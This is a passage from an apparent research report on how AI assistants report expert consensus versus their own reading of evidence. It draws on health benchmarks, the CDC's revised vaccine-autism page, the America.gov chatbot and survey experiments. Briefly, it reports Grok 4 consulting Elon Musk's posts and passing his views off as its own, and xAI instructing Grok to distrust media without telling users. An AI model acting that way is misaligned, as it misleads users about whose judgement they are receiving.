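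In a second version of the test, models answered in their own words and another model, GPT-4o-Mini, judged the answers. The judge was instructed to fail any answer containing a detail that was not in the guidance it was given. An assistant that recited the guidance perfectly, then correctly added that a recent trial casts doubt on it, would fail. The best model scored 74 per cent. Most of the serious errors were omissions and contradictions, but some answers failed because they included extra recommendations. A model trained to do well on this version would learn not to mention evidence that the institution had left out.

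The source becomes even less clear as people describe and reuse the results. In their own summary, Harris and colleagues go from describing knowledge of guidance to calling the best models an "increasingly accurate source of public health information". *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes PubHealthBench, still explains where the questions came from, but describes the test as one of "general public-health knowledge". Someone who sees only the score won't know that it measures agreement with one government's advice.

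In *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions. About 78 per cent of the questions came from health authorities and the rest from questionnaires in journals. For many of the questions, such as how many doses a country recommends, the official position is the right answer by definition. Others only look factual, such as whether people who already have antibodies need a COVID-19 vaccine, which depends partly on how much extra protection an authority considers worthwhile.

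The team checked its answers against peer-reviewed research as well as official guidance, which makes errors in the guidance less likely to go unnoticed. The team also acknowledges that multiple-choice questions can't test whether a model attributes its claims to a source. A model that states an authority's view as its own gets the same mark as one that names the authority.

A developer could instead score answers against the scientific consensus. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues did this in February 2025, when they put health questions that attract misinformation to five chatbots. HealthDay (2026) reports that two experts rated 49.6 per cent of the answers problematic, and according to BMJ (2026) the raters paid particular attention to false balance. The scientific consensus doesn't change when one agency edits a web page, but scoring against it can still penalise an assistant for a correct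 claim that most experts don't yet accept. In 1990, it would have penalised a chatbot for telling patients that bacteria can cause ulcers.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, told parents that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. The earlier wording, quoted by Good Morning America, also ruled out a link with any vaccine ingredient. The agency replaced it on 19 November 2025 (HealthDay, 2025). On its *Autism and Vaccines* page, the CDC now calls the old statement "not an evidence-based claim" because, it says, research has "not ruled out" a role for infant vaccines. It also says that health authorities ignored studies supporting a link, and that federal agencies had spread the old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy. The old statement remains as a heading, now with an asterisk.

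Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, had ordered the change. Most experts did not change their views. In Pharmacy Times, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries and said there was no link between vaccines and autism. Researchers also objected in The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* and Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties*. An assistant that relied on the CDC's page to judge expert opinion would have been about right on 18 November but badly wrong on 20 November.

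The fear that vaccines cause autism began with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a report on 12 children, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children among 537,000 born in Denmark, and found no more autism among the vaccinated. Anders Hviid and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2019 with 657,000 Danish children. The autism rate among the vaccinated was 0.93 times the rate among the unvaccinated, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02.

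The CDC now objects that such studies overlook vulnerable children and that Danish children follow a different vaccine schedule. But Hviid's team looked separately at children who had an autistic sibling or other risk factors, and found no increase among them. In 2015 Anjali Jain and colleagues also found no increase among about 96,000 American children with older siblings, including those whose older sibling had autism. The agency also cautions, fairly, that studies of this kind can't prove causation, but the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in people has the same limitation.

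No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, so it takes very little for an effect to be "not ruled out". The upper end of Hviid's interval is 1.02, so the data fit poorly with an increase of more than about 2 per cent. An effect that small could not explain much of the rise in autism diagnoses.

The CDC has a stronger case about other infant vaccines. It quotes official reviews from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021, which found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The old blanket statement therefore went further than the agency's own reviews of individual vaccines. However, the earlier page also cited indirect evidence against a link. A 2013 study by Frank DeStefano and colleagues found that American children with and without autism had received similar amounts of the substances in vaccines that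 provoke an immune response. The study compared more exposure with less, not vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones, but if vaccines caused autism, one would expect more exposure to do more harm.

The page also mentions a large Danish study of vaccines that contain aluminium, which found no increased risk of developmental disorders. The agency picks out a result from the study's supplementary material: a 67 per cent higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 to 2018. Any study that makes many comparisons will produce some alarming results by chance.

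None of this explains why the wording changed when it did. The latest review cited on the page came out four years before the change and found no new studies of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. For MMR, the agency acknowledges that the reviews found strong evidence of no association with autism. No new evidence has appeared since the change. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, report that by August 2026 Kennedy's research programme had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link. President Trump, who publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism, ordered a cut in childhood vaccine recommendations that month anyway.

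An assistant that had read the studies could have put the probability that MMR does not cause autism above 0.99, both before and after the CDC changed its page on 19 November. It should have been slightly less sure about a less studied vaccine, both before and after the change. An assistant that had told parents "vaccines do not cause autism" only because the CDC said so would have sounded just as reliable until that date, because while an institution is right, nobody notices that an assistant is presenting the institution's position as its own judgement of the evidence.

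### A chatbot limited to official sources

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as answering "only from official government sources". According to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, it runs on Google's Gemini and also uses Grok, from Elon Musk's company. The same day, Kennedy told a conference that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". America.gov cites agencies that Kennedy runs when it answers health questions.

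The physician Céline Gounder sent the America.gov chatbot 37 questions and described the results in CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. When she asked about vaccines and autism, the chatbot said that the CDC's pages contradict one another. It quoted both versions and mentioned that health officials in New York and Colorado reject the new wording. It then said it could not verify a single federal conclusion covering every vaccine.

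The reply described the institution honestly and named its sources, so it wasn't laundering. But Gounder had asked about vaccines, and a parent reading it would learn about a conflict between web pages and very little about the studies, so a question that research on MMR has largely settled would look wide open.

The chatbot did worse on hepatitis B. In December 2025 the CDC stopped recommending that every newborn receive the vaccine. Kennedy had dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine committee, and the replacements he appointed had voted 8 to 3 for the change. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, paused the change because the new committee had probably broken a law requiring balanced advisory panels. The earlier recommendation came back into force, and the government appealed. Gounder asked about the newborn dose in three ways, and each time the chatbot relied on the December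 documents without mentioning the court ruling.

The assistant had told Gounder that it prefers the agency in charge of a programme, and after that the most recent official source. This is usually sensible, because agencies tend to update their pages when the science changes. Here it picked the newest page even though a court had suspended its advice. The evidence on whether the dose protects newborns had not changed, because neither the committee's vote nor the judge's order was a new study of the vaccine.

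The chatbot also made the opposite mistake of relying on outdated information. It told Gounder that most Medicare drug plans cap insulin at $35 a month, which describes a voluntary pilot from 2021, but Congress extended the cap to every plan in 2022. It correctly answered other questions, including ones about raw milk, smoking and what to do about chest pain.

A chatbot's owner can also change its answers without editing a public page. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* reports that on its first day America.gov said that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election. The next day it declined to discuss past elections, though it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever. It isn't clear whether anyone had changed its settings. Refusing to answer isn't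 laundering either, but users had no earlier version of the chatbot to compare it with, whereas they do for the CDC's page.

### Platforms, owners and contrarians

During the pandemic, social media platforms often defined misinformation as whatever contradicted health authorities. In 2020 YouTube prohibited videos that contradicted the World Health Organization or local health authorities on COVID-19. That April the CDC recommended masks for healthy people in public and the WHO did not, so an American video advising on masks was bound to contradict one of them. The WHO changed its advice in June, which changed what the rule prohibited.

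In February 2021 Facebook began to remove claims that the Covid-19 virus was man-made, after consulting the WHO among others. It stopped in May, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin. No decisive evidence had appeared in the meantime, though officials had become more willing to discuss the possibility. (A man-made virus is a narrower claim than an accidental laboratory leak, and experts consider it less likely.) Platforms needed a simple standard because they had millions of posts to judge in an emergency. They could have labelled a post "contradicts WHO advice", but by calling it "misinformation" they told people that the claim was false. A developer who trained a model on the platforms' decisions would have taught the model that the claim was false too.

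An assistant can also present its owner's views as its own. When Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users who asked which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict noticed that it searched for Musk's posts before answering. They could tell only because Grok displayed its searches. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and found no instruction telling the model to do it. He suspected that the model had inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that it should consult his opinion. The company gave a similar explanation and changed Grok's instructions to require independent analysis. The question was more about values than facts, but if Grok had done the same with a factual question, it would have passed off Musk's opinion as its own.

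An assistant's scepticism about institutions can also come from its developer. In the instructions it published for Grok that month, xAI told Grok to assume that opinions from the media were biased, and added that it need not repeat this to users. An assistant with such instructions may describe its doubts as independent thinking when they came from the developer. If it always leans against the official position, its answer depends on the institution as much as it would if it always repeated that position. The revised CDC page makes this harder to notice, because someone who hears the page's wording from a chatbot may think the chatbot is defying the authorities when it is repeating one of them.

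### Reversing the institution's statement

One way to detect whether an assistant is stating an institution's position as a judgement of the evidence is to change only the institution's statement. The test below is original to this report and uses invented numbers.

A tester gives an assistant summaries of several studies of an invented drug, along with a statement from an invented agency. The studies are the same in both versions of the test, but the agency concludes in one that the drug works and in the other that it doesn't. Each time, the tester asks for the probability that the drug works based on the studies alone, and then for the probability taking everything into account. Because the answers vary somewhat between conversations, the tester repeats this many times and averages the results.

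The first figure is a first-order credence, so it shouldn't change. If it does, the assistant is presenting the agency's view as its own reading of the studies.

The assistant's all-things-considered credence should change with the agency's position. Suppose the studies alone make it 0.6 probable that the drug works, and the agency judges such drugs correctly 80 per cent of the time, both when they work and when they don't. If the agency's errors are independent of the assistant's, an endorsement multiplies the odds that the drug works by 4, and a rejection divides them by 4. The assistant's all-things-considered credence should then be 0.86 after an endorsement and 0.27 after a rejection.

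To judge whether an assistant moves too far, divide its odds in the first version by its odds in the second and call the result *R*. In this example *R* is 16. If the assistant treats the agency as right with probability *q*, then

*R* = (*q* / (1 − *q*))², so *q* = √*R* / (1 + √*R*)

An assistant whose credence swings from 0.97 to 0.05 has an *R* of about 610, so it treats the agency as right 96 per cent of the time. The tester can compare that figure with the agency's record. The formula can also be used to identify a contrarian assistant. If its credence is 0.4 when the agency endorses the drug and 0.7 when the agency rejects it, *q* is 0.35, so the assistant treats the agency as less reliable than a coin toss.

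An agency's position justifies some change in the assistant's credence because the agency may have seen unpublished data or may employ people who read trials better than the assistant does. If it has only read the same studies, its verdict adds less than the calculation assumes. How much it adds also depends on why the agency took its position. The likelihood ratio can be high when an agency changes its position after a large trial, but it is close to 1 when a politician orders the change, because the new wording would probably have appeared whether the claim was true or false. The revised CDC page seems to be such a case. If the CDC is right that officials made the old claim to prevent vaccine hesitancy, then the old page was weaker evidence too, and an assistant should rely on the studies.

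The CDC's change was an accidental version of this test because it reversed the agency's wording while the studies stayed almost the same. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports an informal trial the following October, in which ChatGPT still said the best evidence shows the measles vaccine does not cause autism, and cited the CDC for the recommended doses. So ChatGPT had not simply followed the agency, but it may have been repeating what most of its training text states instead of weighing the studies.

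If a test attributes a reversed statement to a real agency, the model may recognise it as fake. Using an invented agency avoids this but limits what the test can show, because a model may respond much more strongly to a name that appears millions of times in its training data.

### The case for relying on institutions

People can check an institution's work. The CDC lists the reviews behind its new wording, so any critic can see that the most recent one is from 2021. Pediatricians could sue over the hepatitis B decision, and a judge could examine how the committee was formed. When an assistant reaches its own conclusion, critics have no minutes to read or committee to question, and the next user may get a different answer.

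An assistant's mistakes are also hard to notice, because they sound like its correct answers. Chen and colleagues examined 150 wrong answers from their vaccine test. About half were overgeneralisations that ignored conditions specific to the vaccine. In one case, a model recommended two doses for people aged 15 and over, who need three. In another, a model failed to recognise pregnancy as a reason to avoid a live vaccine. In Harris and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o1 recommended four weeks of monitoring after a scabies outbreak in a care home, when the guidance specifies 12. Few parents or care workers would spot any of these errors. When an assistant departs from official guidance on questions like these, it is much more likely to be wrong than the guidance.

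Chen and colleagues recommend that vaccine chatbots base their answers on the official guidelines for the user's country, record which document each answer came from, and update the documents regularly. Even with regular updates, a chatbot could repeat America.gov's mistake over hepatitis B, so someone would also have to check that the newest document is still in force. The record of sources helps users only if the assistant shows it to them. A parent told only that newborns don't need the vaccine has no reason to look further, whereas naming the CDC's December page as the source would let them find out that a court has suspended that advice.

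## Stating consensus and credence separately, and what listeners do with it

The patient who asks about the stroke drug may already know that nine in ten specialists accept it. If the assistant gives her a single blended figure, she can't see that it already includes the specialists' view, and she may count that view twice. Giving her the specialists' view and the assistant's own estimate separately prevents this, but only if she understands how the two are related. Experiments suggest that people absorb a plain statement of expert agreement fairly well, but that a dissenting opinion presented beside it can easily mislead them.

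### Counting the specialists twice

With the ratios used earlier, 9 for the specialists' agreement and 1.5 for the hospital records, the assistant's blended odds are 13.5 to 1, a probability of 0.93. Suppose the patient has already reached 9 to 1 because of the survey. If she treats the assistant's figure as a second opinion and multiplies, she gets 121.5 to 1, or 0.99. That leaves less than a 1 per cent chance that the drug is useless, when the evidence supports about 7 per cent. If the assistant had told her only what the records add, she would have multiplied 9 by 1.5 and got the right answer. Few patients multiply odds, but most people become surer when a second source agrees with the first, which is the same mistake if the second source has copied the first.

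Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk give a general remedy in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*. In their example, Jane and James both think there is a 20 per cent chance that a coin is biased, in which case it lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Each flips it five times in private. Jane ends up 65 per cent sure that the coin is biased, and James 39 per cent. The average is 52 per cent, but someone who knew their starting beliefs could work out that they had seen nine heads in ten flips, which makes a bias 83 per cent likely. Jane and James can reach the same answer by sharing likelihood ratios instead of describing their flips. Multiplying Jane's ratio of about 7.5 by James's of about 2.5 gives about 19, which turns the starting odds of 1 to 4 into about 5 to 1.

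James's 39 per cent sounds like doubt, although his flips almost doubled his credence. The assistant's 0.6 can mislead the patient in the same way. Salamon and Rayhawk also describe someone who thinks an acquaintance is moderately clever but not extremely so. Her opinion is evidence that he isn't brilliant if she knows him well, but evidence that he might be if she has met him once and he impressed her, and a listener can't tell which from the opinion alone.

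Salamon and Rayhawk warn that ratios can safely be multiplied only when they come from independent evidence. Giving separate figures therefore wouldn't prevent double counting if the assistant's 1.5 partly reflected the specialists' published views.

### How a cascade starts

Like Lewis, Michael Aird wants people to act on their all-things-considered credences. His forum post *Independent impressions* (2021) adds that they should always make clear whether they are reporting that credence or their independent impression. One of his reasons is that people can start an information cascade if they report only what they believe after deferring to one another.

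In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how sensible people can end up in an information cascade, where they follow earlier speakers whatever their own evidence shows. In a simple version, people announce in turn whether a drug works. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. They hear the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them, and if those announcements and their own evidence balance out, they follow their own evidence. Suppose the first two people say yes. The third has evidence against the drug, but the two yeses outweigh it, so she says yes too. The fourth knows that she would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer and faces the same choice she did. He and everyone after him also say yes, and their evidence is never revealed.

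The first two people are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the next two start afresh. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer in 9 out of 58 cases, or about 16 per cent, however many people join it. If 101 people had announced what their own evidence showed, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Each person in the cascade made the best choice she could for herself. She could have helped the others, without making her own choice any worse, by adding that her own evidence pointed the other way.

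An assistant can have a much larger effect because it is a single source that reaches very many people. A million patients who repeat its answer are all repeating one reading of the records. Specialists may consult it too. If they mistake its 13.5 to 1 for an independent opinion and multiply it by their own 9 to 1, they reach 121.5 to 1. If the next version of the assistant starts from this stronger consensus and multiplies by the same 1.5, it reaches 182 to 1, a probability of about 0.995, although nobody has collected new evidence. Real specialists wouldn't defer so mechanically, but even a weak version of this loop would make a consensus look better supported each time around.

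Keeping the two credences apart may be hard for people as well as for language models. In the comments on Aird's post, one reader suspected that the two would influence each other, and another thought that people who contribute mainly by sharing opinions should partly ignore what others think.

### Formats already in use

Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and doctors have all developed ways of keeping some of these quantities apart.

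| Format | Quality of the evidence | Probability of the claim | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Limited, medium or robust | Separate scale of terms | Low, medium or high |
| ICD 203 (US intelligence) | Reflected in a confidence level | Separate scale of terms | No scale |
| GRADE (medicine) | Very low, low, moderate or high certainty | No scale | No scale |

The IPCC rates evidence and agreement on a grid, which its report writers use as a guide when choosing among five levels of confidence. Its separate probability scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1 per cent) to "virtually certain" (at least 99 per cent). In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues reported a test of this scale in 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, but came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the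 words.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, has seven terms for likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). Analysts can also state their confidence in a judgement, which depends on factors such as the quality of their sources, but they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Readers could easily take "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean "an attack is unlikely".

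The agencies' 2021 summary on the origins of COVID-19 also reported who held which view. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure with low confidence, one agency favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and others couldn't decide. Someone told only that most agencies with a view favoured a natural origin would not have known that their confidence was low.

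Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of presenting the directive's likelihood terms to 924 people. With no guide to the terms, 32 per cent of readers' interpretations matched the directive. With the percentages in brackets after each term, 66 per cent did. Putting the same information in a pop-up or behind a link helped much less, so an assistant should put the number in the sentence itself.

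Under GRADE, the system that the World Health Organization and many medical societies use to write guidelines, panels rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Randomised trials start at high certainty, and a panel can lower the rating for problems such as inconsistent results. Observational studies, including hospital records like those in the stroke example, start at low. A panel can still make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, for instance when the alternative is likely to be fatal. Paul Alexander and colleagues (2014) found that more than half of the WHO's strong recommendations from 2007 to 2012 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. An assistant that reported one of these recommendations as "the evidence clearly shows" would misrepresent the WHO's position, because the panel had rated the evidence as weak.

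Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. People told that the evidence was of low quality trusted it less and thought eye protection less effective than people told nothing about its quality. People told that the evidence was of high quality responded much like those told nothing. Readers apparently assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise, so an assistant misleads them if it doesn't mention that the evidence is poor.

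### An answer for the patient

An answer that keeps consensus and credence apart should state who agrees and how anyone knows, give the assistant's credence, explain any gap, and mention what would change the credence. For the stroke drug it could read:

> In a survey, nine in ten stroke specialists accepted that this drug prevents strokes. Several hospitals have since published patient records that those specialists hadn't seen. I have read the records, and they slightly support the drug, but they are weak evidence, so on their own they would make me only about 60 per cent sure that it works. Taking the specialists' view into account as well, I think the chance is a little over 90 per cent. I would lower that if I learned that doctors had given the drug mainly to healthier patients, or if a large trial found no benefit. I'd suggest talking to your doctor before you stop taking it.

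The answer gives a total as well as the separate parts so that the patient can decide whether to take the pill without doing the arithmetic herself. The total is the least certain figure, though, because it assumes that the specialists' agreement has a ratio of 9. The total would be 0.78 if they had all relied on one review article, which would give a ratio of 2.3, and above 0.99 if they had reached their views independently. A patient who hears the parts can adjust the total if she learns more about how the specialists reached their view.

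Explaining the gap matters most when the evidence points the other way. Suppose the records had a likelihood ratio of one third. By themselves they would make the drug 25 per cent likely to work, and combined with the specialists' agreement they would make it 75 per cent likely (odds of 3 to 1). The assistant would then say that the records count against the drug, that the specialists may be able to explain them, and that it still thinks the drug probably works.

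Most questions don't need so long an answer. When the assistant has no evidence that the specialists lack, two sentences are enough:

> Nearly all specialists accept this, and I don't know of any evidence they've overlooked. I'm about 99 per cent sure it's true.

By including the phrase about overlooked evidence, the assistant tells the listener that its agreement isn't independent support for the specialists' view. If it said only "specialists think so, and I agree", the listener might count its agreement as further evidence.

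### What people do when they hear that experts agree

Most research on how people respond to a stated consensus concerns climate change. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues asked 1,104 Americans what share of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change. They told most participants that the answer was 97 per cent and then asked everyone again. Among those who heard the figure, the average estimate rose by about 13 points, while their own beliefs about the climate changed much less. The team calls perceived consensus a "gateway belief", because it seems to lead to changes in people's own beliefs and then to support for action. Dan Kahan objected that people who saw the message didn't end up significantly more supportive of action than those who hadn't seen it.

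A much larger experiment supports parts of both positions. Većkalov and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people online for *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Before seeing any messages, participants estimated on average that 85 per cent of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. The researchers randomly assigned them to see that the figure is 97 per cent, to see that and also that 88 per cent of scientists consider climate change a crisis, or to a control group that saw neither.

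Većkalov and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The 97 per cent message raised perceived consensus by 0.47. It raised belief that climate change is happening by 0.06, belief that humans are the main cause by 0.10 and worry by 0.05. It had no clear effect on support for public action. Adding the 88 per cent figure made people surer of how far scientists agree that there is a crisis, but no more likely to believe in the crisis themselves.

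People can evidently learn what experts think without adopting it as their own view. This suggests that listeners don't automatically turn a share of experts into a probability, which is encouraging for an assistant that reports consensus and its own credence separately. It also means that a consensus figure may change fewer minds than some people expect. The small change in beliefs doesn't show that people undervalued the experts, though. Someone who already accepted human-caused warming and thought that 85 per cent of scientists agreed had little reason to change her mind on learning that the figure was 97 per cent. The effect on belief in climate change was larger among people whose first estimates of the consensus were lower.

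The message also didn't backfire among people who might have resisted it. Right-leaning participants and those who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates somewhat more than others, probably because they started further from the true figure. The participants came from convenience samples, in which 68 per cent had a university degree and 82 per cent lived in urban areas, so the effects could differ in the wider population.

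### When dissent appears beside the consensus

The patient in the stroke example hears both the consensus and a second figure, which may sound like disagreement. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how people judge expert agreement when they see one quotation from each side. The study used real votes and comments from the standing poll of economists that the Clark Center now runs.

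Each of 393 participants saw one statement and the exact percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93 per cent thought that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. The economists were divided on the other two statements. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. The comments gave no further information about how many economists held each view, so they shouldn't have affected participants' estimates of how much the economists agreed.

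People who read the comments perceived clearly less agreement on the statements with strong agreement than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the divided statements. The order of the percentages and comments didn't matter. When participants predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree, the distortion was smaller and could have been due to chance. A concrete question like this may help people use the percentages.

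Koehler found a similar effect with film reviews, where participants estimated a film's overall score from a count of its positive, mixed and negative reviews. Also reading the best and worst reviews made them less able to tell well-liked films from mediocre ones. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt and so couldn't skim it, at 0.59 standard deviations compared with 0.29 and 0.35 in two other versions. An assistant's own reading of the evidence, with reasons, will probably also hold a user's attention better than a survey percentage.

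An argument against the consensus can weaken the effect of stating it more than a short quotation can. In a 2017 experiment with 2,167 Americans, van der Linden and colleagues told some participants about the 97 per cent consensus on climate change, which raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. Others were told the same thing but also saw a petition that claimed signatures from more than 31,000 dissenting scientists, and their estimates hardly changed. When the researchers added a detailed warning that, among other things, fewer than 1 per cent of the signatories had a background in climate science, about two thirds of the gain remained.

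Northwestern's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* reports that participants gave less weight to people who deny climate change when they read a statement emphasising the broad consensus of experts. This fits Koehler's findings, because a consensus statement can reduce a dissenter's influence without removing it. An assistant that mentions dissent should therefore tell people how many experts share the dissenting view. It should also make clear that its own credence isn't another expert's vote.

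### How readers judge an assistant's confidence

Readers also have to judge how far to trust the assistant. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They couldn't see the probabilities the models had assigned to those answers.

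The researchers measured how well these probabilities and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were compared at random, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The readers' estimates were higher for the right one only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were also overconfident in the models. The models' explanations evidently left out much of the information about reliability that their probabilities contained.

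In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the answers. Readers sensibly trusted "I am not sure" less than "I am somewhat sure", and that less than "I am sure". But they also trusted longer answers more, even though length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The model answer above is several times longer than "about 93 per cent", so the patient may trust it more simply because it explains more.

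Steyvers and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the wording of every answer had matched the model's probability. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. They got this result by discarding the cases where wording and probability didn't match, so they haven't shown directly that an assistant speaking this way would have the same effect. The improvement didn't help readers answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. Readers chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model. Someone who learns that an assistant is unsure still needs a better source, and the specialists' view can sometimes be one.

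All of these models are now old, and none of the experiments had an assistant tell people that its reading differed from the experts'. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* describes a University of Pennsylvania study that compared a chatbot built on GPT-4o with official material about the HPV vaccine. At first both increased people's intention to vaccinate about equally, but after 45 days the official material had done better. The study measured persuasion, and a persuasive answer can leave people with a poor understanding of the evidence.

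A direct test would give each of four groups one of the four answers about the stroke drug, then ask each person what share of specialists accept the drug and how likely it is to work. The researchers would then tell everyone that half of the specialists had changed their minds after reading the records, and ask again. If stating both figures works as intended, the people who heard both should answer the first two questions most accurately and revise their answers most sensibly.

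### Confusion, motivated choice and trust

Until someone runs such a test, critics can reasonably worry that two figures will confuse people. A patient who remembers only "60 per cent" from the model answer will think worse of the drug than if she had heard the blended figure alone. The assistant can reduce this risk by saying whether its evidence supports or opposes the experts, and how strongly, and by giving the blended figure in a separate sentence. For a user who wants a quick answer, it could give the blended figure first and the parts if asked, provided it says that the figure includes the experts' view.

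People may also choose whichever figure suits them. A patient who dislikes the drug's side effects could quote the 60 per cent, and a company that sells the drug could quote the nine in ten. The 27-country experiment is only partly reassuring, because participants who might have resisted the consensus had no lower figure to choose instead. A blended figure removes this choice, but it prevents honest listeners from checking how the assistant weighed the experts.

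An assistant is most likely to inflate fringe views if it treats its own doubts as noteworthy every time it reports a consensus. Many of those doubts will be mistaken, and repeating them all would produce the false balance that Koehler studied. The assistant should use the short form unless it has specific evidence that the experts haven't considered, or a specific reason to think they misjudged the evidence.

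Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues more broadly in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) that openness can lead people to withdraw trust that scientists deserve. Most people can't check scientific claims, so their trust depends partly on their idea of how good science works. That idea is often wrong. They may expect scientists to have no serious disagreements, for example, or never to discuss how to present a result. When they see what scientists actually do, they may conclude that something has gone wrong. John's main example is the 2009 theft of emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Many people read ordinary, blunt exchanges between colleagues as proof of fraud, but later inquiries found none.

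By the same reasoning, a patient who thinks real experts always agree could take "nine in ten" to mean that nobody knows, and the assistant's explanation of the records would make this misunderstanding worse. She might end up with a more accurate belief about the drug if the assistant just told her it works.

John is probably right that openness sometimes has this effect, but the effect may usually be small. In five experiments with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that disclosing uncertainty about a number reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the disclosure used words instead of a range. Concealment also does harm when people discover it. One of the inquiries into the stolen emails defended the researchers' honesty but criticised them for not being open about their data. The CDC's revised page on autism claims that officials wanted to prevent vaccine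 hesitancy, and gives this as a reason to distrust their earlier statement.

John's argument also depends on people trusting the institutions that would speak for the experts. According to TechTarget, a survey of 2,205 American adults found that about half trust the CDC's advice, down from 75 per cent in 2022. Someone who doesn't trust the CDC has little reason to accept an answer that rests only on the agency's position. She may still listen if the assistant separately explains what the trials found.

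## What developers' and governments' written rules say

A written rule could require an assistant to tell the patient which of its claims report expert agreement and which are its own reading of the evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all published instructions for their assistants, and the US government has set conditions for the language models it buys. None of these texts contains that rule, though most have clauses that come close:

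| Text | Nearest reporting policy | Requirement about labels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | The assistant's own credence, which should already take experts into account | No explicit label, but a ban on misleading impressions |
| OpenAI's Model Spec for ChatGPT | A blend of how widely people accept a view and how good its evidence is | Opinions should carry the names of those who hold them |
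| xAI's 2025 prompts for Grok | The assistant's own credence | None |
| US executive order and budget office memorandum | None in particular | Users must be able to see any ideological judgement the developer builds in, unless they asked for it |

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and a copy from June has nearly the same wording in its honesty clauses. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to be based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also wants Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to".

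The clause about official bodies is easier to defend than the one about experts. An assistant that followed it would not have changed its answer about the MMR vaccine when the CDC rewrote its page. Disagreeing with experts is riskier, and Anthropic doesn't define what counts as a good reason to do it. As the earlier calculations showed, the same apparent flaw in the evidence could be a good reason to disagree about an untested medical practice but a poor one in a mature science.

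Anthropic leaves this to Claude because it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, which can't anticipate every situation. It concedes that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. When Claude disagrees with experts about a disputed fact, outsiders will therefore struggle to tell whether it followed the constitution.

The calibration clause doesn't specify whether Claude should report a first-order or an all-things-considered credence. The second reading makes more sense, because an assistant that ignored expert agreement would be badly calibrated. But an all-things-considered credence combines Claude's own assessment and expert opinion in one number. Whether Claude should also report the two separately depends on the other honesty clauses, such as the one about volunteering information a user would want.

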